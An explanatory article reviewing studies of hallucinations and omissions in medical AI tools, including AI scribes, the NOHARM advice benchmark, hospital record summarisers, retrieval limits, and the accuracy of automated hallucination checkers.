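Tortus AI employed all the authors, and two of them reviewed every annotation and scored the harm. The company had an interest in low error rates, although it published experiments that went badly. The article doesn't report how often the two doctors agreed before the senior clinician intervened, so it is hard to tell how much the counts depend on the clinician's judgment.

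### What changing the prompt did

Three of the experiments show how much the instructions mattered:

| Experiment (25 notes each) | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: revised prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: list the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The prompt in Experiment 3 described every decision as "life or death" and instructed the model not to add anything that wasn't in the transcript. Experiment 8 kept that instruction but dropped the warning. It also gave more specific instructions: include all important negatives, such as the absence of a fever, always record whether the patient has drug allergies, preserve quantities, and write "unknown" where the status of a problem is missing. Similar instructions might have helped the doctor whose note left out allergy and smoking status.

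Hallucinations and omissions both fell from Experiment 3 to Experiment 8, and both rose in Experiment 5, probably because the model wrote the note from its own list of facts, so anything it lost or distorted while making the list carried over. But compared with the company's original prompt, Experiment 8 had fewer omissions and slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor. These results don't fit a fixed trade-off between the two errors.

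In another series, the model had to put its notes into a structured format for patient-record software. Over several revisions of the prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, minor omissions from 130 to 54 and hallucinations from 4 to 3. However, Asgari and colleagues compared the prompts on the same 25 consultation transcripts that they used to improve them, so the final prompt may work less well on other consultations. Even if it does not, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is statistically compatible with major omissions in one of every nine notes in the long run.

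### Advice on real cases

Medical advice has to include the right actions even if nobody has mentioned them, while a note only has to report what people said. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested advice on 100 real cases from Stanford in which a primary care doctor had sent a specialist a written question about a patient.

Three physicians chose 149 candidate cases from 4,356 recent ones. Specialists then approved or rejected them, and Wu and colleagues kept ten from each of ten specialties. The specialists made minor changes, such as adding a missing detail, to 61% of the cases.

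Next, eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as a blood test, a drug or a trip to the emergency department. After doctors merged the duplicates, 4,249 actions remained, about 42 per case. Three doctors rated each action on a nine-point scale without seeing one another's ratings. The scale covers the harm of carrying out a bad action and of leaving out a good one, so both kinds of error have the same levels of severity. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

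The three ratings fell within three adjacent points for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Random ratings would do so about 19% of the time, so the agreement is good. However, this figure appears to leave out the actions that the doctors considered uncertain, which are probably the ones they disagreed about most. Also, if none of the eight models generated an important action, it may be missing from the list, and no model would lose marks for omitting it.

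The models being tested write a plan in their own words. According to the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* from the research group ARISE, several language models then compare the plan with the specialists' list. Wu and colleagues report that these judging models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

The latest version of the study, from July 2026, adds ten variants of each case and focuses on 20 general and medical models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained at least one potentially severe error. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, up from 76% in the version that Reiter read. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Rates for general models ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, according to *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their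 Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026).

For comparison, Wu and colleagues calculated that a doctor who did nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, the list contains no action that would be severely harmful to leave out. If omissions account for four-fifths of the cases that Llama 4 Maverick got badly wrong, it made a severe omission in about 20% of all cases, which is more than half of the cases where one was possible.

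Klaus and MacCarthy write that chatbots' medical advice could cause severe harm "almost one in ten times" at best. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rates that way, because they apply to a selected set of cases that were puzzling enough for a doctor to ask a specialist. The questions came from doctors rather than patients, and the harm is potential, since nobody followed the advice.

### Bad advice is not always a hallucination

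The study compares omissions with what it calls errors of commission, in which the model recommends something inappropriate. These are different from hallucinations. In one case, a doctor asked whether a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma could continue taking nivolumab, a cancer drug, after a severe reaction to an infusion of it. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

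Gemini's advice is dangerous, though it may contain no false statements. Gemini even warned that a second reaction could be worse. The plan also lacks the referral, at least in the shortened form that Wu and colleagues print, so one bad decision can produce both kinds of error, as with the wrong dose in the doctor's note. Most of the severe mistakes in the study were omissions rather than harmful recommendations. Reiter's summary, that most of the mistakes were omissions rather than hallucinations, is less accurate. It is unknown how many of the harmful recommendations rested on a hallucinated fact.

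Wu and colleagues also calculate precision and recall with weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm, so that missing one severe item counts as much as missing 24 mild ones. Recall was lower than precision for nearly every system. Omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models.

This suggests that cautious models can be dangerous. An earlier version of the study measured "restraint", the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable. Across 177 models and combinations of models, safety was highest at moderate restraint. Wu and colleagues then tested some models with two prompts. In the first, they told the model to make no more than five recommendations unless more were necessary and to avoid harm at all costs. In the second, which was less restrictive, they told it to maximise benefit and minimise harm. Under the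 second prompt, GPT-5, which was already restrained, gave safer advice, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended more to begin with, gave less safe advice.

In a similar result from the latest version, a prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the scores of general models but lowered those of the clinical tools, which did best without it. Asking for completeness helps models that leave too much out but can make other models' answers worse.

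Companies have since announced results for newer systems. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) reports that Doximity's own tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Medscape, a medical information company, announced in November 2026 that its Clarus model scored 88.6% on "NOHARM v2", ahead of published scores of 86.2%, 84.5% and 80.0%. Both companies are advertising their products. An overall score of 88.6% doesn't mean that 11.4% of the answers are harmful, and it doesn't show how the errors divide between omissions and bad recommendations.

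Several researchers on the study have ties to AI companies. One is a paid consultant for Meta and Google DeepMind, among others, and two more consult for Google as visiting researchers. These ties are weaker than employment, and the results don't obviously favour Google or Meta, since the best general model came from OpenAI and the worst from Meta.

### A form with fixed fields

By contrast, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI scribe, a program that documents a conversation, made 36 wrong entries and only 10 omissions in 2,160 items.

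Menz and colleagues had ten pharmacists take turns playing the pharmacist and the patient in interviews about the patient's medicines. The one playing the pharmacist wore smart glasses with a camera. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then used each recording to fill in a form with the patient's name, date of birth and allergies, and with five details about each medicine, such as its strength and what it was for. The researchers used 10 recordings to refine the prompts and kept the other 100 for a single final test, which is a better safeguard against tuning the prompts to the test data than Asgari and colleagues had.

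The scribe made few omissions mainly because the form already set out what to record, and an empty field is easy to notice. The model also checked its first draft against the video for errors and omissions. It still had difficulty reading each item correctly. For example, the scribe confused a 145 mg tablet with a 160 mg one and got nine dates of birth wrong. By contrast, a model that condenses a consultation has to choose from everything that was said. The structured notes at Tortus AI also had set headings, but the model had to decide what to put under each one, and omissions still outnumbered hallucinations by 54 to 3 in the best version.

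The way Menz and colleagues count errors also contributes. They classify each faulty field as either a wrong entry or an omission, never both. In one interview, the patient was allergic to prawns and the scribe recorded no known allergies. They count this as a wrong entry, but the form has also lost the allergy. By the rules used for the doctor's note, the scribe made 36 false positives and up to 46 false negatives. (The second number is slightly too high, because a few wrong entries filled fields that should have been blank. The scribe recorded that one medicine was for pain, for instance, when nobody had said so.)

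Menz and colleagues then gave the model only the sound from the same recordings. Treating each filled field as a claim gives these approximate figures for precision and recall:

| | Correct | Wrong entry | Omission | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and sound | 2,114 | 36 | 10 | 98% | 98% |
| Sound only | 1,750 | 52 | 358 | 97% | 81% |

Without the video, omissions far outnumbered wrong entries. The pharmacist held up a box without reading aloud many of the details printed on it, and the share of correct entries for strength and dosage form fell from 97% to 28%. Most of the new omissions therefore aren't failures of the model. When the recording didn't include a detail, the model usually left the field empty instead of guessing, which was the right response. But the form was still missing a sixth of the contents that the next doctor needs.

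The same ambiguity affects other studies of audio-only scribes. Menz and colleagues cite an earlier study that found more than 20 errors per note in 14 notes, over 80% of them omissions. Asgari and colleagues counted about four errors per note. The two studies used different models and prompts. The earlier study also compared the notes with clinicians' completed versions, while Asgari and colleagues compared them with the transcript.

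With so few errors, the quality of the human reference matters too. One pharmacist wrote it, a second questioned 45 entries, and a third decided that 11 of these needed correcting. The reference needed about a quarter as many corrections as the scribe's output. The same three people built the scribe and marked its answers. None of them had to rate how harmful an error was, so a wrong date of birth counts as much as a wrong dose.

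The interviews were also easier than real ones. The rooms were quiet and well lit, the labels were new, and the "patients" were pharmacists who had brought their medicine boxes. If a real patient left the boxes at home, there would be no labels to film, and the results could be closer to those for sound alone. Even in these conditions, accuracy for patient details ranged from 80% to 100% depending on the pharmacist.

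### Doctors leave things out too

Asgari and colleagues argue that their best notes had fewer errors than notes written by people. They cite a 2022 study by Francesco Moramarco and colleagues, in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. Experiment 8 had 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in all 25 notes together, but these counts aren't directly comparable with the human figures, which include minor errors. With its 74 minor omissions added, Experiment 8 had 3.4 omissions per note, only slightly fewer than the human writers. The best structured notes had 2.2.

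In a more direct comparison, clinicians at Tortus AI wrote notes from transcripts, and reviewers marked them by the same rules they used for the model's notes. The clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less. Even this comparison is somewhat artificial, because doctors usually write notes from memory rather than from a transcript.

Comparisons of medical advice have a similar weakness. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, points out that most of them use simulated cases and so don't establish that a system is safe or effective in real care. Hospital pilots with real patients come closer to establishing this. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with real cases but no live patients. Each of 101 generalist doctors wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they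 liked.

Doctors with access to AI scored higher than those without it, but lower than many AI systems working alone. A written test may understate what doctors know, since they may leave out steps that seem obvious. However, the doctors received almost the same instructions as the models, including the request to be complete, and penalizing long answers barely changed the models' ranking.

The doctors often left out good recommendations the assistant had given them. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case, and those who sent more did not score higher. Their plans included useful actions the assistant had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or the assistant did.

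## Observations of systems in everyday use

In controlled reviews, researchers choose the cases and sometimes script the consultations, but a tool in a working hospital has to process whatever is in the patient's record, which may be hundreds of notes by dozens of people. Bodanki and colleagues (2026) evaluated one such tool, Epic IP Insights, which summarises patient records in a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an article on a health-technology company's website, describes their results.

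### A summariser built into hospital records

The tool produced 706 summaries, and on average it used only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. To look for hallucinations, Bodanki and colleagues built a checker that splits each summary into short claims. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with doctors' judgments on five more and ran it on the other 671. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in those 671 summaries.

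That is about seven flagged claims in a summary with 60 claims. The 12% is a share of claims, although the article's title suggests that the tool is wrong 12% of the time. The share of summaries with at least one flagged claim is probably much higher. The article also calls the flagged claims "fabricated", which may be too strong. A flagged claim could be an invention, a wrong date or a true detail for which the checker found no support, and the article doesn't give separate figures for these.

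The checker also makes mistakes. It agreed with the doctors on 96.95% of the 295 claims in the five test summaries and disagreed on nine. If it errs at the same rate everywhere, the true hallucination rate is about 9% if all its mistakes are false alarms and about 15% if they are all missed errors. Five summaries are a very small sample, so the real range could be wider.

The article gives no omission rate. The closest figure is the 5.8%, which Yesil Science treats as damning, but it does not measure recall. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so one good discharge summary may cover most of what matters in a two-week stay, but a penicillin allergy might appear only in a single old note. Measuring recall would require a list of reference facts from the full records.

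Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of summaries, each pair made by generating a summary twice. The two versions matched word for word in 32.7% of the pairs and had the same meaning in 37.9%, so about 239 of the roughly 259 pairs that differed in wording also differed in meaning. Some of the differences may be trivial, and new notes may have arrived between some of the runs. But a doctor who reads one version can't tell what the other would have included.

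Earlier tools had to be selective because models could process little text at once. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a tool from the same vendor that used the original GPT-4 of March 2023 at UC San Diego Health. The notes and the summary together had to fit into 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. The tool worked from discharge summaries and from notes by emergency and outpatient physicians. Users could also choose the notes themselves, in which case they would at least know which ones the summary left out.

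In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found Epic IP Insights easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. The second figure seems worrying, because the tool's summaries contain an average of seven flagged claims. Yesil Science instead presents it as a sign of deep scepticism.

### Notes from real consultations

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts from their own clinics, but most rated fewer. In total, the physicians rated 356 drafts, or 4.7% of the notes.

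For each draft, the physician answered questions about four types of error:

- **Accidental inclusion:** the draft contains something from the visit that is inaccurate or attributed to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's.
- **Hallucination:** the draft contains inaccurate information that nobody discussed.
- **Omission:** the draft lacks something that the physician would have included when writing the note without AI.
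- **Bias:** the draft includes or omits something that could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group.

The physicians then rated each error from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm), assuming that nobody corrected it. The table shows the number of drafts at each level. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Severity | Accidental inclusion | Hallucination | Omission | Bias |
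|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 28 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All drafts with the error | 33 (9.3%) | 41 (11.5%) | 64 (18.0%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| Share rated 4 or 5 | 15% | 22% | 11% | 2 of 4 |

One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded diabetes. Both errors were rated 4. A draft that omitted a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication was also rated 4, and one that left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed was rated 5.

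Taylor and colleagues describe omissions as the most frequent of their four categories of error, but they divide false positives between two categories, accidental inclusions and hallucinations. Some accidental inclusions were merely irrelevant, such as a remark about the ability to use a computer. But a spouse's medication in the patient's note is a false claim about the patient, and most studies would call it a hallucination. Depending on how many drafts had both errors, between 41 and 74 drafts had an accidental inclusion or a hallucination, compared with 64 that had an omission, so false positives and omissions may well be about equally common.

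Hallucinations were more often serious than omissions, as Asgari and colleagues found with mock consultations. But only nine hallucinations and seven omissions were rated 4 or 5, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The low number of omissions is harder to explain. Asgari and colleagues counted nearly four per note, while more than four-fifths of the drafts in Taylor and colleagues' study had none that worried the physician. The studies used different scribes, and Taylor and colleagues counted drafts with omissions rather than individual omissions, so a draft with five counted once. They also seem to have grouped drafts with errors of severity 0 with drafts that had no errors.

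How the physicians looked for errors probably matters more. They had no transcript to compare the draft with, unlike Asgari and colleagues' reviewers, and they rated it about four hours after the visit, on average. They could notice a hallucination by spotting something unfamiliar in the draft, but to notice an omission they had to remember what was missing. They also judged the draft against the note they would have written, and doctors' own notes have omissions too.

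Nineteen of the 356 rated drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained such an error. The rated drafts may not have been typical, because the physicians were enthusiastic early adopters and some rated far more drafts than others.

The physicians could still correct these errors in the drafts, but how much they edited varied widely. In the vendor's editing figures for 960 notes, the median physician-approved note differed from its draft by 9% of the words, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no edits. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The figures don't show whether a note went unedited because the draft was perfect or because nobody read it carefully.

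*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger pilot in Hawaii, where 79 clinicians used a scribe for more than 25,000 notes. The clinicians rated 494 of the notes on five-point scales for accuracy, which included freedom from hallucinations, and for thoroughness, which included freedom from critical omissions. According to the counts in the paper's table, 84.6% of the notes got one of the top two ratings for accuracy and 80.8% for thoroughness, though the paper's text gives 86.6% and 82.5%. The notes therefore did slightly worse on omissions, but the raters were again the scribe's users, working without a transcript.

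### Summaries written from every physician's note

In *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries*, Grolleau and colleagues (2026) piloted a program at Stanford that drafts the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. From August to October 2025, the program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new drafts every night for one inpatient unit and emailed them to the physicians, who could use them or not. According to *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract about the same program, its input was every signed physician note from the admission, so it didn't have to choose which ones to read.

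Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that physicians rated 100 summaries and found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. As at Davis, the reported rate depends heavily on how errors are labeled. Quoting the 2% as the rate of false statements would leave out the inaccuracies.

The omissions had several causes, according to the medical reference service epocrates (2026). Some of the missing events happened after the program wrote the draft, and some of the missing information was in parts of the record other than the notes. In other cases, the program had the information but did not identify it as important. A better search of the physicians' notes would not have prevented any of these omissions.

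### What doctors correct

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to read a draft and fix it before signing. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this arrangement in a children's emergency department. For 59 of the 117 children analysed, staff put together the discharge documents from templates as usual. For the other 58, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft and a clinician reviewed it.

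The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. Both kinds of error are false positives, which a clinician could in principle find by comparing the draft with the chart. An extra claim stands out because the clinician has no memory of it. A wrong expansion is easier to miss because it appears where the clinician expects an expansion and often sounds plausible. In a medical note, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis.

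Reviewers rated none of the remaining discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. This is encouraging, but 58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out a serious error in up to one record in 20. Yesil gives no figures for omissions, so it is unclear how many the model made and how many the clinicians filled in. Clinicians would probably have found omissions harder to spot than the abbreviations, because nothing on the page marks a missing fact.

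### Two ways to lose a fact

Many medical tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search of the patient's record comes first and the model receives only the notes it finds. Roberts and colleagues point out that a fact can go missing at either step. The search may miss the note that contains it, or the model may receive the note and leave the fact out of its answer.

Suppose that the patient with dizziness has a long record, and that her penicillin allergy appears only in a dentist's note from six years ago. A doctor asks the tool for a summary of her blood-pressure problem. The search retrieves notes that resemble the request, such as those about amlodipine and dizzy spells, but misses the dentist's note, so the model never receives the allergy and can't mention it. Even if the search finds the note, the model may still omit the allergy by treating a tooth extraction as irrelevant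 to blood pressure.

When a summary omits a patient's allergy, the doctor can't tell from the summary whether the model left it out or never received it. A better model would help only if the allergy was in its input.

The effects of the two steps multiply. If the record contains ten facts that belong in the summary, the search finds eight and the model includes six of those eight, then:

recall = 8/10 × 6/8 = 6/10

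Improving the model alone could raise recall to at most 8/10, which would require it to include everything it was given. A perfect search with the same model would raise recall to 7.5/10, if the model kept the same share of a longer list.

### What a source link can show

The usual safeguard against hallucinations is to link each claim to the note it came from. Scout, a search tool for patient records that Gao and colleagues built at Duke University, does this for every claim in its answers. If a summary gives the patient's dose of amlodipine as 10 mg, the doctor can follow the link, read "5 mg" in the note and correct the mistake. An invented detail, such as a stroke in the patient's father, would have either no link or a link to a note that doesn't mention it.

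Roberts and colleagues consider links a clear way to check claims, though imperfect because few users follow them. They know of no equivalent for omissions. A link has to be attached to a claim, and a summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy has no sentence about penicillin for the doctor to click on. The only complete check is to read the whole record, which the tool was meant to save the doctor from doing.

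Links also do little to reveal outdated information. If a summary reports last year's kidney test instead of Tuesday's, the link will lead to last year's result and confirm the number, without showing the newer test. A doctor who has checked five links and found every claim correct may even become too confident that the summary is complete.

A tool could show which notes it had read, so the doctor would at least know if it had read only 5.8% of the notes. The doctor would still have to open the rest to find out whether they contained anything important.

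### Will search be the limiting factor?

Roberts and colleagues predict that, as models improve, search failures will limit medical tools more than hallucinations will. They argue that language models have advanced rapidly since 2017, while the core of search has barely changed. Many systems still use BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the request, giving more weight to rare words. Newer systems compare numerical representations of meaning, but often need to be combined with methods such as BM25 to work reliably.

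One of their examples is TREC-COVID, a 2020 contest in searching for research about the new virus. A basic system from the 1960s won the first round. By the third round, the organisers had released enough judged results for teams to tune their systems, and modern methods were clearly better. This weakens the example's support for their argument, because the old method led only until the new ones had data to learn from. But hospitals seldom have such data for their own records, and a system tuned on one hospital's notes may not work well on another's.

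They also say they know of no large study of how omissions affect medical AI tools, because recall is hard to measure in a large collection. If a patient has 2,000 notes, nobody will read them all for every test question. Researchers instead run several search systems, pool the top results from each and have people judge only those. Suppose the pool contains 40 relevant notes and the tool found 30 of them. Its recall appears to be 75%. But if every system missed another 20 relevant notes, the tool's recall is really 50%. The method can therefore give only a rough upper bound on recall.

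A language model could read the rest of the notes, but Roberts and colleagues doubt that this would settle the matter. They quote the search researcher Ian Soboroff's remark that "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem". A model that could reliably recognise every relevant note could do the search itself.

That remark also suggests a solution that Roberts and colleagues discuss only briefly, which is to have the model read the entire record instead of searching it. They concede that longer inputs will reduce omissions, but object that reading everything is slow and expensive, that irrelevant text is undesirable in a prompt, and that records will keep growing as hospitals exchange more data. Such constraints can change quickly. The limit at UC San Diego was 8,192 tokens, and only two years later the Stanford program could take in every physician's note from a hospital stay, although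 that is still much less than a lifetime of records.

Programs that search repeatedly might also help. After reading the notes about dizziness, a program could search again for other names of the same drug, or check for allergies before mentioning any treatment. In the example above, a second search that found one of the two missing facts would raise the limit on recall from 8/10 to 9/10. Later searches would help less if they failed for the same reason as the first. A program also needs a cue to search further, and nothing in the notes about her blood pressure suggests that the dentist's note exists.

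The forecast seems right about omissions, but its explanation of their cause is less certain. Epic IP Insights used a low share of the notes, which fits the view that the choice of notes can be a severe bottleneck. But a quarter of the Stanford summaries had omissions even though the program received all the physicians' notes, partly because it failed to identify what was important. Longer inputs may only move omissions from the search to the model, since a model that receives 2,000 notes has far more to choose from than one that receives 20. Hallucinations are not yet a minor problem either, since nearly 12% of claims in the seven-hospital study were flagged.

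### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose a lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a brief, and the chatbot invents one precedent and leaves out a real one that would have won the case. The opposing lawyer looks up the invented precedent and can't find it. The judge reprimands the lawyer in a written ruling, which journalists and researchers can add to their counts of invented citations. Nobody looks up the missing precedent because nobody involved knows about it, so when the client loses, the case appears to have been weak.

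A count based on court rulings would therefore contain many invented citations and hardly any missing precedents, even if missing precedents were far more common. Any other count that depends on users noticing errors, such as a count of complaints to a vendor or corrections to a medical note, would be skewed in the same way.

The trial in the children's emergency department shows how large this bias can be. The drafts contained as many wrongly expanded abbreviations as unsupported additions, but counting only the clinicians' corrections would have made additions look three times as common. The bias is likely to be greater for omissions because, unlike these two errors, they are not visible on the page.

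Users also send fewer reports as a tool becomes routine. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that searches patient data and medical literature. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it. The hospital then opened it to all staff, and 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations over five months. The volume of feedback still fell, which a hospital that relied on complaints might have mistaken for an improvement in the assistant. Yuksel concludes that routine use discourages voluntary reporting and that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

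The errors people report also depend on what they are asked. For a continuing study, Roberts interviewed eight clinicians about AI tools. All eight brought up hallucinations, but none had given serious thought to omissions until Roberts raised the subject. All then agreed that omissions were a significant concern. At Davis, where the rating form included a question about omissions, physicians reported them in more drafts than any other error on the form.

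## Tests of the tools that look for hallucinations and omissions

Yuksel recommends automated monitoring, which requires a tool that can check every note. When hallucinations are rare, most of the tool's flags can be false positives even if it is fairly accurate.

### How checkers work

The most direct method, also used in the tests with long answers, is to compare each claim with a source. Some checkers use a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Others give both texts to a large language model, called a judge, and ask it to find the errors. This method tests only whether a claim is grounded in the source, so it would accept Germain's hot-dog title if his page were the source.

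Sampling can detect hallucinations without a source text. The checker has a model answer the same question several times and tests whether the answers agree, on the assumption that the model will repeat what it has learned and vary what it invents. If only one of eight notes about the patient mentions a stroke, the model probably invented it. SelfCheckGPT, a program from 2023, works this way. Sampling can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

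Other checkers use the model's internal activity. A model computes thousands of numbers for each word it writes, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany false statements. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues call such methods white-box in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (2025). Black-box methods use only the text, and grey-box methods have partial access, for instance to the probability the model gave each word. People who use a commercial model through a website usually have only the text.

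### Which result is "positive"?

Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *PerHalluEval*, tested whether 12 models could tell correct Persian answers and summaries from hallucinated ones. Like Jacovi and colleagues, they call a hallucination that the model accepts as fact a false positive. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, use the opposite convention:

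| What the checker does | If "positive" means factual | If "positive" means hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a sound text (false alarm) | false negative | false positive |
| Passes a hallucination (missed error) | false positive | false negative |

A reader who compares "false positive rates" from the two papers would therefore be comparing missed errors with false alarms.

The share of hallucinated answers a checker catches and the share of correct answers it rejects both matter, because a checker can get a perfect score on either one by giving the same verdict every time. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 81.3% of the hallucinated answers in Hosseini and colleagues' test but also rejected 52.9% of the correct ones. Dorna2, a model tuned for Persian, rejected only 3.3% of the correct answers but caught only 4.4% of the hallucinated ones.

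Kadotani and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were true without giving them a source. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, 83.8% of the sentences it flagged were false, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 11% of the true sentences.

### When hallucinations are rare

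The 83.8% applies only to a test in which half of the sentences are false. Suppose a better checker catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of sound sentences. At the rate that Asgari and colleagues found, 1,000 sentences from medical notes would contain 14.7 hallucinations. On average, the checker would catch 13.2 of them, miss 1.5, and wrongly flag 98.5 of the 985.3 sound sentences, so only about 12% of its flags would be right.

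The same checker looks much better where hallucinations are more common:

| Hallucinations per 1,000 sentences | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 98.5 | 12% |
| 120 | 108 | 12 | 88 | 55% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share in the first row would fall from 83.8% to about 7%, even though the model would be no worse at telling true sentences from false ones.

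Suppose a program deletes every sentence the checker flags. Hallucinations fall by 90%, but the program also deletes 98.5 sound sentences, more than seven for every hallucination removed. A note of 29 sentences, the average in Asgari and colleagues' study, would lose nearly three sound ones, and one of them could be the sentence recording the penicillin allergy. The checker's false alarms therefore become omissions, while the hallucinations it misses remain in the answer.

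Showing the flags to a doctor avoids these omissions but takes time, because the doctor would have to check about 112 sentences to find 13 hallucinations. This is still far better than checking 112 random sentences, which would contain fewer than two hallucinations. But a doctor who learns that seven out of eight flags are wrong may stop reading them. For half of the flags to be right, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1.3% of sound sentences.

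### FaithBench and hard cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested checkers on difficult summaries in *FaithBench*. They started with summaries by ten models and chose passages on which five popular checkers often disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, then labelled 660 summaries.

GPT-4-Turbo did best of the 12 checkers, with a balanced accuracy of 58%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a checker flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes, so random guessing would score 50%.

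This result is weak evidence of how well checkers do on ordinary summaries, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. If five checkers split three to two over a summary, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40% and 60%. Three versions of MiniCheck, a checker that wasn't used to choose the summaries, scored between 50% and 55%, which suggests the summaries really were hard to judge.

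They were hard for people too. In the first round, the annotators' agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose only after they discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues added two labels for grey areas: "questionable", where people may reasonably disagree, and "benign", where the addition is unsupported but reasonable or welcome. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate was 49% when counting only unwanted hallucinations and 84% when counting all three kinds.

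The checkers and models in FaithBench are now obsolete, and newer benchmarks use longer texts. *LongNovel* (2026) tests checkers on summaries of novels. The checkers wrongly flagged some accurate summaries for using different words from the novel or leaving out a minor detail. When they flagged a missing detail, they mistook an omission, probably a harmless one, for a hallucination.

### Planted errors and natural ones

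Natural hallucinations are rare and take experts a long time to label, so researchers often test detection tools on planted errors instead. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tools that detect planted errors well also detect natural ones well.

The researchers planted errors by changing the source. In one consultation transcript, a model replaced every reference to knee pain, so the transcript no longer supported the summary, which still said "knee pain". Medical scribes checked the edits. To identify natural errors, scribes labelled the statements in summaries written by four language models.

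The table shows how closely some checkers' scores followed the number of errors in a summary. A correlation of 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Checker | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| A model asked to count the errors | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| A model that looks up each fact from the summary in the full transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 |
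| A model that lists the facts in both texts and compares the lists | 0.43 | 0.36 |

FENICE and AlignScore are general-purpose checkers. None of the nine existing measures that BN and colleagues tried had a correlation above 0.16 on natural errors. Their own method, which compares two lists of facts, reached 0.36, perhaps because a list leaves out the greetings and repetitions of a conversation. That correlation is still weak, and its margin of error is wide.

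The correlation between a checker's error counts and the true counts doesn't measure how many false alarms the checker raises. A checker that counted exactly ten errors too many in every summary would have a perfect correlation, but its false alarms would make it useless to a doctor.

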